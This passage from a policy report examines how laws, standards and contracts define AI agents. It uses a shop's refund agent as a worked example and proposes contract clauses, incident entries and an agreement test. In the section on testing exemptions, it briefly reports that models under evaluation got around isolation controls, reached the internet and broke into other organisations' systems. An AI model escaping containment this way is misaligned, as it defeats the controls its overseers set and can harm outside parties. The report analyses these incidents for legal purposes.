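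Duties also depend on a company's role. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses it. *Mind the Gap* argues that this division breaks down for agents. In its example, a deployer puts an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in an agent loop and gives it access to a live database. According to the paper, the Act has no clear framework for deciding who is liable.

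That claim is too strong. The Act distinguishes a model from a system built on it, and a company can be the provider of a system it builds for its own use. If the shop's developers did what the paper describes, the shop would probably be both provider and deployer of the agent. The case is harder if the shop buys an agent with two tools, `find_order` and `check_policy`, and then adds `issue_refund`. Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Act has no equally explicit rule for a refund agent, so the contract should state who is responsible for tools the shop adds.

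*Mind the Gap* also objects to the Act's reliance on a system's "intended purpose", because nobody can foresee the steps an agent will take. But the Act's risk categories depend on the purpose, and the support agent's purpose is to deal with complaints about orders, however many tool calls a case takes. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose agent sold with a browser and a code tool, because its purpose could be almost anything. A provider that tried to list the foreseeable misuses would produce either an endless list or a vague one.

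*Mind the Gap* quotes a 2025 European Commission report on the European market for agentic AI, which describes agentic AI as "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask". A market report cannot change the scope of a law, so a supplier could not use this description to show that a product with only one agent is exempt from the Act.

### When testing falls outside the Act

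The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption became contentious in 2026, after agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. The dispute is about whether it covers such tests, which a definition of "agent" would not settle.

The exemption depends partly on whether a model or system has been "placed on the market". A developer testing an unreleased model can invoke it more easily than one testing a model that European customers already use. Many tests fall between these two cases. For example, a developer might put a released model into a new harness and argue that the combination is a new system that has not yet been placed on the market.

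The other is "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption doesn't cover. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. OpenAI had meant to keep its July evaluations off the internet, but its models got around the controls and reached Hugging Face. A developer can argue in such a case that it planned a laboratory test and never meant to test the system for its intended purpose in the real world. Critics can reply that the conditions became real once the agents reached a real company's computers.

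The words "for its intended purpose" support the developer's claim to the exemption. But if only the plan counts, a developer whose isolation fails keeps the exemption, even though one that openly arranges a supervised trial with real users loses it. That would be odd for a law meant to protect people outside the laboratory. A developer that deliberately gave its agents internet access, as AISI did in the UK, would have a weaker claim to the exemption than OpenAI. The exemption covers only the AI Act, so exempt tests must still comply with other EU law and with national laws against breaking into computers.

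The shop's case is simpler. If it tries out the support agent on real customers with real money, the conditions are not simulated, even if the shop calls it a "test".

### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

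According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order requires federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless amended separately. The order doesn't bind private companies, although six technology leaders, including the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the copy that Trump posted.

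| Document | Term to expect |
|---|---|
| A new report or web page from a federal agency | "Super Intelligence" or "SI", often mixed with "AI" |
| An existing federal statute or regulation | "Artificial intelligence" |
| A federal contract signed before the order | Whatever it said before |
| A document from a California state agency | "Artificial intelligence" |
| The shop's contract with its supplier | Whatever the two companies choose |

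The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that a federal statute already gives "artificial intelligence". Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans define. Such systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options. A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) uses the same definition for "AI", so "AI" in that order and "SI" in the later one cover the same systems. Both the old and new forms of the shop's email program would count as Super Intelligence, and a modern spam filter very likely would too.

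This creates a problem because "superintelligence" already had another meaning, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. The word usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Six days before Trump signed the order, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a ban on superintelligence, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

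The support agent is thus Super Intelligence under the order but not superintelligence in the bill's sense. A supplier's promise that its product "contains no superintelligence" could be true under the bill and false under the order. Spelling does not show which meaning is intended. The order uses two capitalised words and the industry usually writes one, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) also uses the single word for the president's term.

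The borrowed definition is supposed to be temporary. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to submit proposed legislative language covering a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing references to AI in statutes. That gave him until 28 November. No proposal seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still giving the borrowed definition, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Congress would have to pass any proposal before it changed a statute, and Representative Ted Lieu of California has promised that Congress will not use "SI" for AI in general.

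Federal agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, first describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 Office of Science projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the order with his own, which has state agencies keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of the federal term.

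Dickey thinks organisations' main task is to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all. A compliance officer who searches federal websites only for "AI" could miss guidance from the new Super Intelligence Task Force. The kettle shop doesn't need to rename anything, but companies that sell to the government face the problem sooner, since Wiley expects the new term to appear in solicitations and other procurement documents while older contracts still say "AI".

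### Two bills in Congress

Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The definition in their summary depends on what a system can do, so a system could meet it without running in an agent loop.

The other main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), it draws on a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, and proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the duties, which include incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, would vary with the developer's size.

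The sponsors of both bills describe them as being about powerful models and the companies that build them, and neither description uses the word "agent" to specify who has duties. The supplier of the shop's agent would therefore probably have no duties as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act if it built a harness around someone else's model, even if the harness let the model make payments without any checks. A lawyer who needs a firm answer would need to read the definitions in each bill's latest text, because amendments can change them. Neither bill will bind anyone unless Congress passes it.

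### Standards that are still changing

ISO/IEC 22989 has defined "AI agent" since 2022 as something automated that senses, responds and acts to achieve its goals. One amendment to the standard covers generative AI. The international working group on foundational standards began work on a second on 26 October 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology*, an entry in the German standards body's list of projects. The entry doesn't give the second amendment's scope, so it might or might not change the definition of an agent.

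If the shop's contract defines "agent" by reference to "ISO/IEC 22989 as amended from time to time", a future amendment could change the shop's obligations without either party signing anything. To avoid this, the contract can cite "ISO/IEC 22989:2022" and include the definition itself.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February 2026, introduces a programme and does not set out a definition. It describes agents only as "capable of autonomous actions", which is too broad to distinguish them from simple automatic devices. The initiative has three parts: supporting industry-developed standards, encouraging open-source protocols for agents, and funding research on agents' security and identity. NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines as part of the first.

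The security overlays are the part most likely to affect how agents are built. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as limiting access and keeping logs. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. For the support agent, an overlay might specify how to apply the least-privilege control to a tool that issues refunds.

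NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases. One is "Using SI Agent Systems (SI Agents) – Single Agent", and another is the equivalent for several agents. The other three cover generative AI, predictive AI and developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. There is no draft of either agent overlay yet, so a supplier that claims to comply with "NIST's agent overlay" cannot be referring to any actual controls in it.

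The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it COSIS to follow the president's order. NIST did not change its earlier publications, so the concept paper still has the old name.

Once NIST finishes the overlays, they will matter most to US federal agencies, which already have to use the 800-53 catalogue for their information systems. The shop could adopt them voluntarily or require its supplier to follow them. Having separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems is sensible because it accounts for the extra risks of agents trusting one another's output without implying that an agent working alone is harmless.

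### Singapore's framework

Singapore released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the framework's working definition, which covers systems that use AI agents and can "plan across multiple steps" towards set objectives. The framework states that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and instead lists common features. According to that list, agents usually have some independence in planning and acting over several steps to achieve a user-defined goal.

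The support agent fits this definition reasonably well. Its tool calls are the several steps, and the wording doesn't seem to require a second agent. It is less clear whether the goal is "user-defined", because the shop set the goal of handling complaints but the customer asked for the refund. The word "usually" means that a system can lack one of the features and still count. That suits a voluntary framework, which helps readers decide what to consider, but it is too loose for a rule enforced with fines.

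Raji and Bashir believed that only Singapore had a formal framework that explicitly addressed agentic AI, and that neither the EU nor the US had one. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a framework. The government of New South Wales had already issued guidance on using and deploying AI agents in October 2025, and the six security agencies, including American ones, published theirs in May 2026. None of these documents, including Singapore's, has the force of law.

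### What "Mind the Gap" found

*Mind the Gap* is the most ambitious attempt to judge official definitions of agentic AI. It compares eleven documents with the technical documentation of six developers. Where the developers agree on how agents work, the paper uses their account as its benchmark, and it then looks for technical mistakes in each document. The eleven differ greatly in legal force:

| Kind of document | Documents in the survey |
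|---|---|
| Binding law | The EU AI Act |
| International principles | The OECD's and G7's principles, counted as one |
| Official frameworks and guidance | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and publications from the UK's data protection regulator, Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales |
| Official descriptions of technology | A page from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the European Commission's market report |
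| Academic working paper | A proposal for AI agents that obey treaties |
| Company press release | A Bank of Singapore announcement |

Only one of these is a law, though the paper calls them "regulatory instruments and industry frameworks". The paper also uses Singapore's general AI framework from 2020 and reports that this framework does not define agentic AI. Singapore's 2026 framework does define it, and came out two months before the paper.

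It finds four recurring errors. The first is describing software in human terms, as when New South Wales writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide". The paper warns that regulators may then try to govern an agent's "judgement" and neglect its permissions. The warning is fair, though the paper's own merged definition also describes agents as "perceiving context" and "planning". Such verbs are hard to avoid, and do little harm in a document that also specifies what the software may access.

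The paper is right that the EDPS and the Commission's report make a second error when they treat the number of agents as what makes a system agentic. A single agent that can write to a live database can do more damage than several models that only exchange messages.

The third mistake, according to the paper, is describing autonomy as a matter of degree. The paper holds that a system becomes an agent when a developer puts a model in a loop and connects it to tools, and that this is a difference in kind. But two agents with identical loops can differ in how often they wait for a person's approval. The EU AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" is also less of a mistake than the paper suggests, because it is meant to bring many kinds of system within the Act. The Act does not scale its duties to an autonomy score.

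The last error is confusing stored text with learning. In most agents the model stays fixed after deployment, and only the stored text changes. The paper warns that a law could demand a new certificate each time an agent "learns", when "the system has not changed at all". That is true of the model but not of the system, which includes the stored text. If someone adds a note to the support agent's files saying that damaged kettles always qualify for two refunds, the shop may lose more money even though the model is unchanged.

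*Mind the Gap* blames these errors mainly on drafting without computer scientists or engineers. It cites no drafting records to support this, and one of the frameworks it criticises comes from NIST, which employs many of both. Its other explanations are more convincing: verbs for human actions come to mind most easily, and many official definitions date from when AI systems mostly made predictions.

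The survey can also misread legal language. The UK regulator warns that an agentic system's purposes may be "too wide". In data protection law, the purpose belongs to the organisation that uses the data. If the shop collects addresses "for anything the agent may find useful", its purpose is too wide even before the agent runs. The survey instead treats the purpose as the program's. It argues that a program cannot widen its own purpose, because its instructions and tools set the limits.

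The paper claims that regulators define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5 systems", and so create a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents, which use a single model to plan and carry out several steps. A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects those who meet its conditions from liability. None of the eleven definitions, as the paper presents them, mentions these levels. The levels also differ from the five described earlier, in which level 3 means that the user acts as a consultant. The paper also rejects the idea that autonomy comes in levels.

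The support agent uses a single model and is not agentic AI under the EDPS's definition, but that narrow definition comes from a technology briefing and does not exempt the agent from the laws below. The EU AI Act applies to it as an AI system, and European data protection law applies because it processes customers' names and addresses by automated means. The buyer of the cracked kettle has the same rights over faulty goods whether one agent, ten agents or an employee reads her email. In the US, the federal definition of artificial intelligence would also cover the agent.

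The danger is that future rules could copy the EDPS's definition. Suppose a city requires an independent audit of every "agentic AI" system that its departments buy, and uses this definition because it comes from an official source. The city would audit a team of agents that drafts the parks newsletter, but skip a single agent that can refund parking fines.

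## How to write definitions that different organisations can share

A definition from an official source can still be wrong for the decision at hand, as with the city that would audit its newsletter agents and skip the one that refunds parking fines. The shop and its supplier could write better definitions together, but that takes time, and people who recommend it often assume that it helps. Raji and Bashir call definition the "foundation and fulcrum" of governing agentic AI. They cite Bent for this, and most of the 21 papers in their review are conceptual or legal. Bent shows that definitions conflict and that a policy article has already cited one advocacy group's version. The person who wrote that version also co-wrote the article, and Bent names no policy that went wrong as a result.

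### What unclear terms cost

The evidence is strongest for evaluations. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, nearly all of them in five harnesses. In a harness called Pi, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.0%. In Claude Code, Fable passed 63.0% and Astra 55.4%. A report that names the models but not the harness could therefore put either one ahead.

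The harness matters most when the models are similar in ability. Among the five best models, the median spread was 9.6 percentage points across harnesses and 7.9 across models. Among all 18 models that ran in every harness, it was 8.3 across harnesses and 47.9 across models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harness settings, and they ranked the same in all three. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits its argument to long tasks and models of similar ability. It recommends that evaluators either run every model in one named harness or vary both and report both effects.

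"Passed" needs a definition too. One ShellBench task was to choose a restaurant from conflicting records. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed all nine checks, mostly because the others did not name the files they had relied on. The success rate is therefore 98% or 26%, depending on what counts as passing. Even with a shared definition of "agent", readers need the rule for passing, and the name and version of both the model and the harness.

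Lassiter and Bent write that unclear definitions influence users' expectations and trust, but the evidence they rely on is weaker than it first looks. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) first sorted 102 products marketed as agents by what their makers promised: operating other software, creating things such as slides, or doing research and making recommendations. Then 31 people, mostly frequent chatbot users but all new to agents, spent an hour each thinking aloud as they used Manus or OpenAI's Operator. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

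Participants generally finished these tasks, which the researchers had kept simple, and were impressed with the agents. But many did not know what the agent would do with a prompt. Some hesitated in case the agent did far too much, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Others typed only the first step of a job, and the agent treated it as the whole job. When Operator asked people to "take over" and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they had to make the slides themselves. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and many users didn't notice when Operator froze.

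These users misjudged what the two agents would do, but the study doesn't show that an unclear definition of "agent" was the cause. Both products met the researchers' criteria for an agent, and the researchers didn't try different definitions or include a chatbot group for comparison. Researchers could run a direct test by telling half the participants that "take over" means "sign in, then hand control back" and comparing the two halves. That explanation would probably help participants more than any definition of "agent".

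Incident counts differ because people count different things. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports in March 2026, but they described only 1,366 incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) started with 602 candidate records of agent failures and kept 487 after merging duplicates. Somebody suffered actual harm in 38% of all the records, but in only 24% of those in which a generative AI system took the action. Neither percentage is the risk of running an agent, because nobody recorded how many agents ran without trouble.

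The gap can be much larger. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. It found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the entries described one person each, three reported safety tests of chatbots, and three were composite accounts that could cover many people. Anyone who adds up entries from several databases first has to decide what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three databases, merges duplicates, and counts each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any lawsuits that follow from it.

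The claim that duties fall between organisations is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Reid and colleagues describe a risk they call semantic divergence, in which two organisations use the same status labels or units with different meanings. Suppose a customer's AI agent asks a shop about her refund and receives the reply "accepted". The shop means that the payment provider has taken the instruction, but the agent tells her that the money has arrived. She spends it, and her bank charges her for an overdraft. The shop and the agent's maker can each show that their system worked as documented. A shared definition of "accepted" would prevent this, but it would not solve another problem in the same study, in which nobody can trace what happened because the organisations have no shared log.

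### The case against defining terms early

A product may change after a contract defines it. When Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of its virtual machine, any contract that defined the product as running inside one became wrong. Bent considers similar objections to a framework with five dimensions, which may not capture new kinds of system and which a decentralised field may ignore, as it may any standard. Bent replies that the framework can gain dimensions and that researchers can adopt it where they find it useful. That works for researchers, but one party to a contract can't adopt a new meaning alone. The parties can instead fix the meaning now and agree when they will reconsider it.

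Definitions also give suppliers a reason to rename their products. If a rule covers "agents", a supplier can sell its refund system as a "workflow assistant". If buyers pay extra for agents, it can call an ordinary chatbot an agent. Shome and colleagues warn that some products marketed as agents may have none of an agent's usual properties, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found ambiguous language common in product descriptions. This is a good reason not to base a definition on what the supplier calls its product. Renaming is less of a problem for a test that an engineer can run, since a new name doesn't change the result. A supplier might still redesign the product to get a different result, for instance by adding an approval button that staff click without looking, so reviewers have to check how people use the product.

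Rules about permissions and effects may matter more than what a system is called. A $100 limit at the payment provider works whether or not anyone calls the system an agent. Benthall and Clark argue that users need evidence that a system does their particular job, which general test results for its model can't supply. They add that a company with good tests for the job can often replace the LLM with something simpler. If the shop did this, its refund system might no longer be an agent under most LLM-based definitions, but it could still pay a fraudster.

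The contract could leave "agent" undefined and define "refund", "approve" and "incident" instead. The $100 limit is unclear until someone specifies whether it applies to each call or each order, and whether another agent's approval counts. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), inconsistent definitions cause friction because definitions determine obligations, while several ways of classifying incidents can coexist because they answer different questions. The shop and its supplier need to agree on what "wrong refund" means, but their engineers can still classify agents in different ways.

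### Seven steps, applied to refunds

1. **Say what decision the definition serves.** The shop wants to know which systems need a refund limit, a named owner and a yearly review.
2. **Choose an observable test.** "Can this software cause a refund before an employee approves it?" is a question an engineer can answer, by trying it with the payment provider's test account and checking which credentials the software can use. "Does it reason autonomously?" is not.
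3. **List included and excluded cases.** The support agent and the email program are in, and the delivery chatbot and the thermostat are out. Awkward cases are the most useful. If the shop had written "payment" instead of "refund", it would have caught its payroll software.
4. **Fix the unit counted.** Mengesha and colleagues offer a template with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. The shop's version might be: "Among orders on which a customer complains to the support agent, how many wrong refunds does the payment provider pay per month?"
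5. **Cite the source and its version.** A refund that was wrong under version 3 of the returns policy may be right under version 4.
6. **Map the other party's terms.** The two sides should write down where their words differ, including where one side has no equivalent.
7. **Set a review date.** The shop should also name events that trigger an earlier review, such as a new tool that can move money.

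The sixth step might produce a table like this one, for an invented supplier:

| Supplier's term | Shop's nearest term | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund system | The supplier leaves out the email program, because code fixes its steps |
| Action | Tool call | None, but one tool call can make 20 refunds |
| Incident | Wrong refund | The supplier counts support tickets, and the shop counts payments |
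| Approved | No equivalent | The supplier includes approval by another agent |

### A contract clause and an incident entry

A supplier's first draft might read:

> The Supplier shall ensure that the AI Agent operates within appropriate guardrails and shall promptly report any incident.

The supplier could leave out the email program, treat a sentence in the prompt as a guardrail, and report 20 wrong payments as one incident a month later. A repaired version could say:

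> 1. "Refund System" means software that can cause the payment provider to refund a customer before an employee approves that refund, whatever the Supplier calls it. It includes any script the software runs.
> 2. At signing, `support-agent` and the email-sorting program are Refund Systems. The delivery chatbot and the payroll software are not.
> 3. The Supplier shall enforce, in code outside the model, a limit of $100 in total refunds per order. A Refund System may exceed the limit only after an employee of the Shop has approved the order number and the amount.
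> 4. "Wrong Refund" means each payment made to the wrong person, in the wrong amount, or contrary to version 3 of the Shop's returns policy.
> 5. The Supplier shall report every Wrong Refund within 24 hours of discovering it.
> 6. The parties shall review these definitions on 1 June 2027 and before the Supplier adds any tool that can move money.

People can still disagree about whether the policy covers a cracked lid, so the contract should also name someone to decide. A lawyer would need to add what happens when the supplier breaks the clause.

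Incident reports need the same treatment. Suppose the script for the kettle recall refunds all 20 buyers twice the price. A vague entry might say: "On 3 November the AI agent malfunctioned and took unauthorised actions on several orders. We have resolved the issue." A reader can't tell from this what failed or how many people it affected. Here is a repaired entry, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
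|---|---|
| Event | On 3 November 2026 at 14:10, a script refunded 20 buyers $128 each instead of $64 |
| Counts | 1 tool call, 20 wrong refunds, $1,280 overpaid |
| Harm | Actual: the payment provider confirms all 20 payments |
| System | `support-agent`, with the versions of its model and harness |
| What the model did | Wrote a script containing the wrong amount |
| What the harness did | Ran the script without checking the amounts in it |
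| What people did | Staff asked for one full refund per buyer, and nobody reviewed the script |
| Authority | Staff had allowed $64 per buyer |
| Limits | The $100 limit did not apply, because the script contacted the provider directly |
| Sandbox | None: the script ran on the shop's own computer |
| Attacker | No sign of one |
| Evidence | The script, the harness log and the provider's 20 refund IDs |
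| Unknown | Why the model doubled the amount |
| Definitions | The supplier contract, clauses 1 and 4 |

The model, the harness and people have separate rows because similar harm can have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. Recording both only as "collision" would hide the difference. The "Unknown" row follows Kumar and colleagues, who mark a field as missing when the source doesn't establish it. In their scheme, the recall is a case in which the agent acted, nobody attacked it, and the harm was real.

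### Testing whether two readers agree

Suppose the shop keeps the word "agent" in its security policy and wants to know whether different people would apply its definition alike. Two people who didn't write the definition each read descriptions of 20 systems, without conferring, and decide whether each one is an agent. The shop then revises the definition and repeats the test. These results are invented:

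| | First draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 9 | 10 |
| Both say no | 6 | 8 |
| Only the first reader says yes | 3 | 1 |
| Only the second reader says yes | 2 | 1 |
| Agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 50.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.80 |

Two people who guessed would also agree on some systems, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

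Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With the first draft, the readers agreed on 15 of the 20 systems, so pₒ is 0.75. The first reader said yes to 12 systems (60%) and the second to 11 (55%). If each had said yes at random at those rates, both would say yes to 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%, and both would say no to 0.40 × 0.45, or 18%. Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.51, so kappa is 0.24 ÷ 0.49, or 0.49. The readers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. After the revision, kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or 0.80.

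The five disagreements are more useful to the drafter than the score. If the three systems that only the first reader called agents are all fixed workflows with one model step, the definition needs a sentence about workflows. The second test should use 20 new systems, because a drafter can easily adjust the wording to fit the old ones. With only 20 systems, one changed answer still moves kappa noticeably.

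Kappa also depends on the mix of systems. If both readers say yes to 18 of the 20 systems and each says yes alone to one of the other two, they agree on 90%, as in the revised test. But kappa is about −0.05, because two people who say yes to nearly everything would agree about that often by chance. The shop should therefore include plenty of likely agents and likely non-agents, and keep all four counts.

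The readers have to work independently. Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for their registry because the second person, who checked all 487 records, could see the first person's labels. *Whose Risks Count?* used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as its readers. Models with similar training can make the same mistakes, as Reid and colleagues point out, and kappa would count a shared mistake as agreement.

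High agreement doesn't show that a definition is useful. "An agent is any product with 'agent' in its name" would get a perfect agreement score of 1 on a mixed list of products, but a supplier could avoid it just by renaming a product. The shop can test whether a definition is useful by checking if it covers the systems that made last year's wrong refunds. If the email program made half of them and the definition excludes it, the definition misses a major source of the errors, even if the two readers agree perfectly.

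### A published glossary, checked by the same steps

Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government, dated 10 August 2026, ends with a long glossary. Its licence lets anyone copy most of the text with attribution, so a company might well paste the glossary into a policy.

The study aims to help organisations work out which rules the agents in a system share and who can apply which controls. Several of its definitions help with this. "Singular governance" means that one organisation deploys every agent and chooses the rules, which a reader can check from a list of owners. An "instance" is a running agent with its own context, and many instances can share one specification. If the shop runs 50 copies of its support agent in December, its inventory can list one specification and 50 instances. Other definitions can't be checked by observation. "Agency", for example, includes the ability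 to "form intentions", which logs don't record.

The glossary gives few borderline cases, and it and the study's main text seem to disagree on a simple one. Suppose a router agent passes each email to a refund agent and never hears back. In the main text, a multi-agent system has at least one connection between agents, so this seems to qualify. But it fails the glossary's requirement that each agent's behaviour can depend on the others, because the router's doesn't depend on the refund agent's.

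The main text and the glossary also differ on "harness". In the main text, a harness may include checkpoints where a person approves an action, but in the glossary it lets the model act continuously "without intervention". On a strict reading, software that waits for staff to approve a $140 refund is a harness only under the main text's definition. Another entry says nearly the reverse of what it must mean. It states that evaluation can show that a capability is present but "cannot rule out absence" when someone has a reason to hide it, when the problem is that evaluation can't prove absence.

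The glossary has no entry for "tool call", "sandbox", "control plane" or "authority", although its entry on unsanctioned transactions depends on an agent's "current authority". It defines kinds of failure but not what counts as one incident. It names standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 without their years and sets no review date. It also doesn't map its terms to other organisations' usage, so a reader wouldn't learn that it defines "confused deputy" more narrowly than the six security agencies do.

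These are reasonable gaps in a glossary written to accompany one study, but a company that copies it into a contract would have to fill them. For "harness", the shop could write:

> "Harness" means the software that runs the agent loop, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. It includes software that pauses for a person's approval, but excludes the model and the payment provider. This definition is adapted from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 10 August 2026, and its next review is on 1 June 2027.
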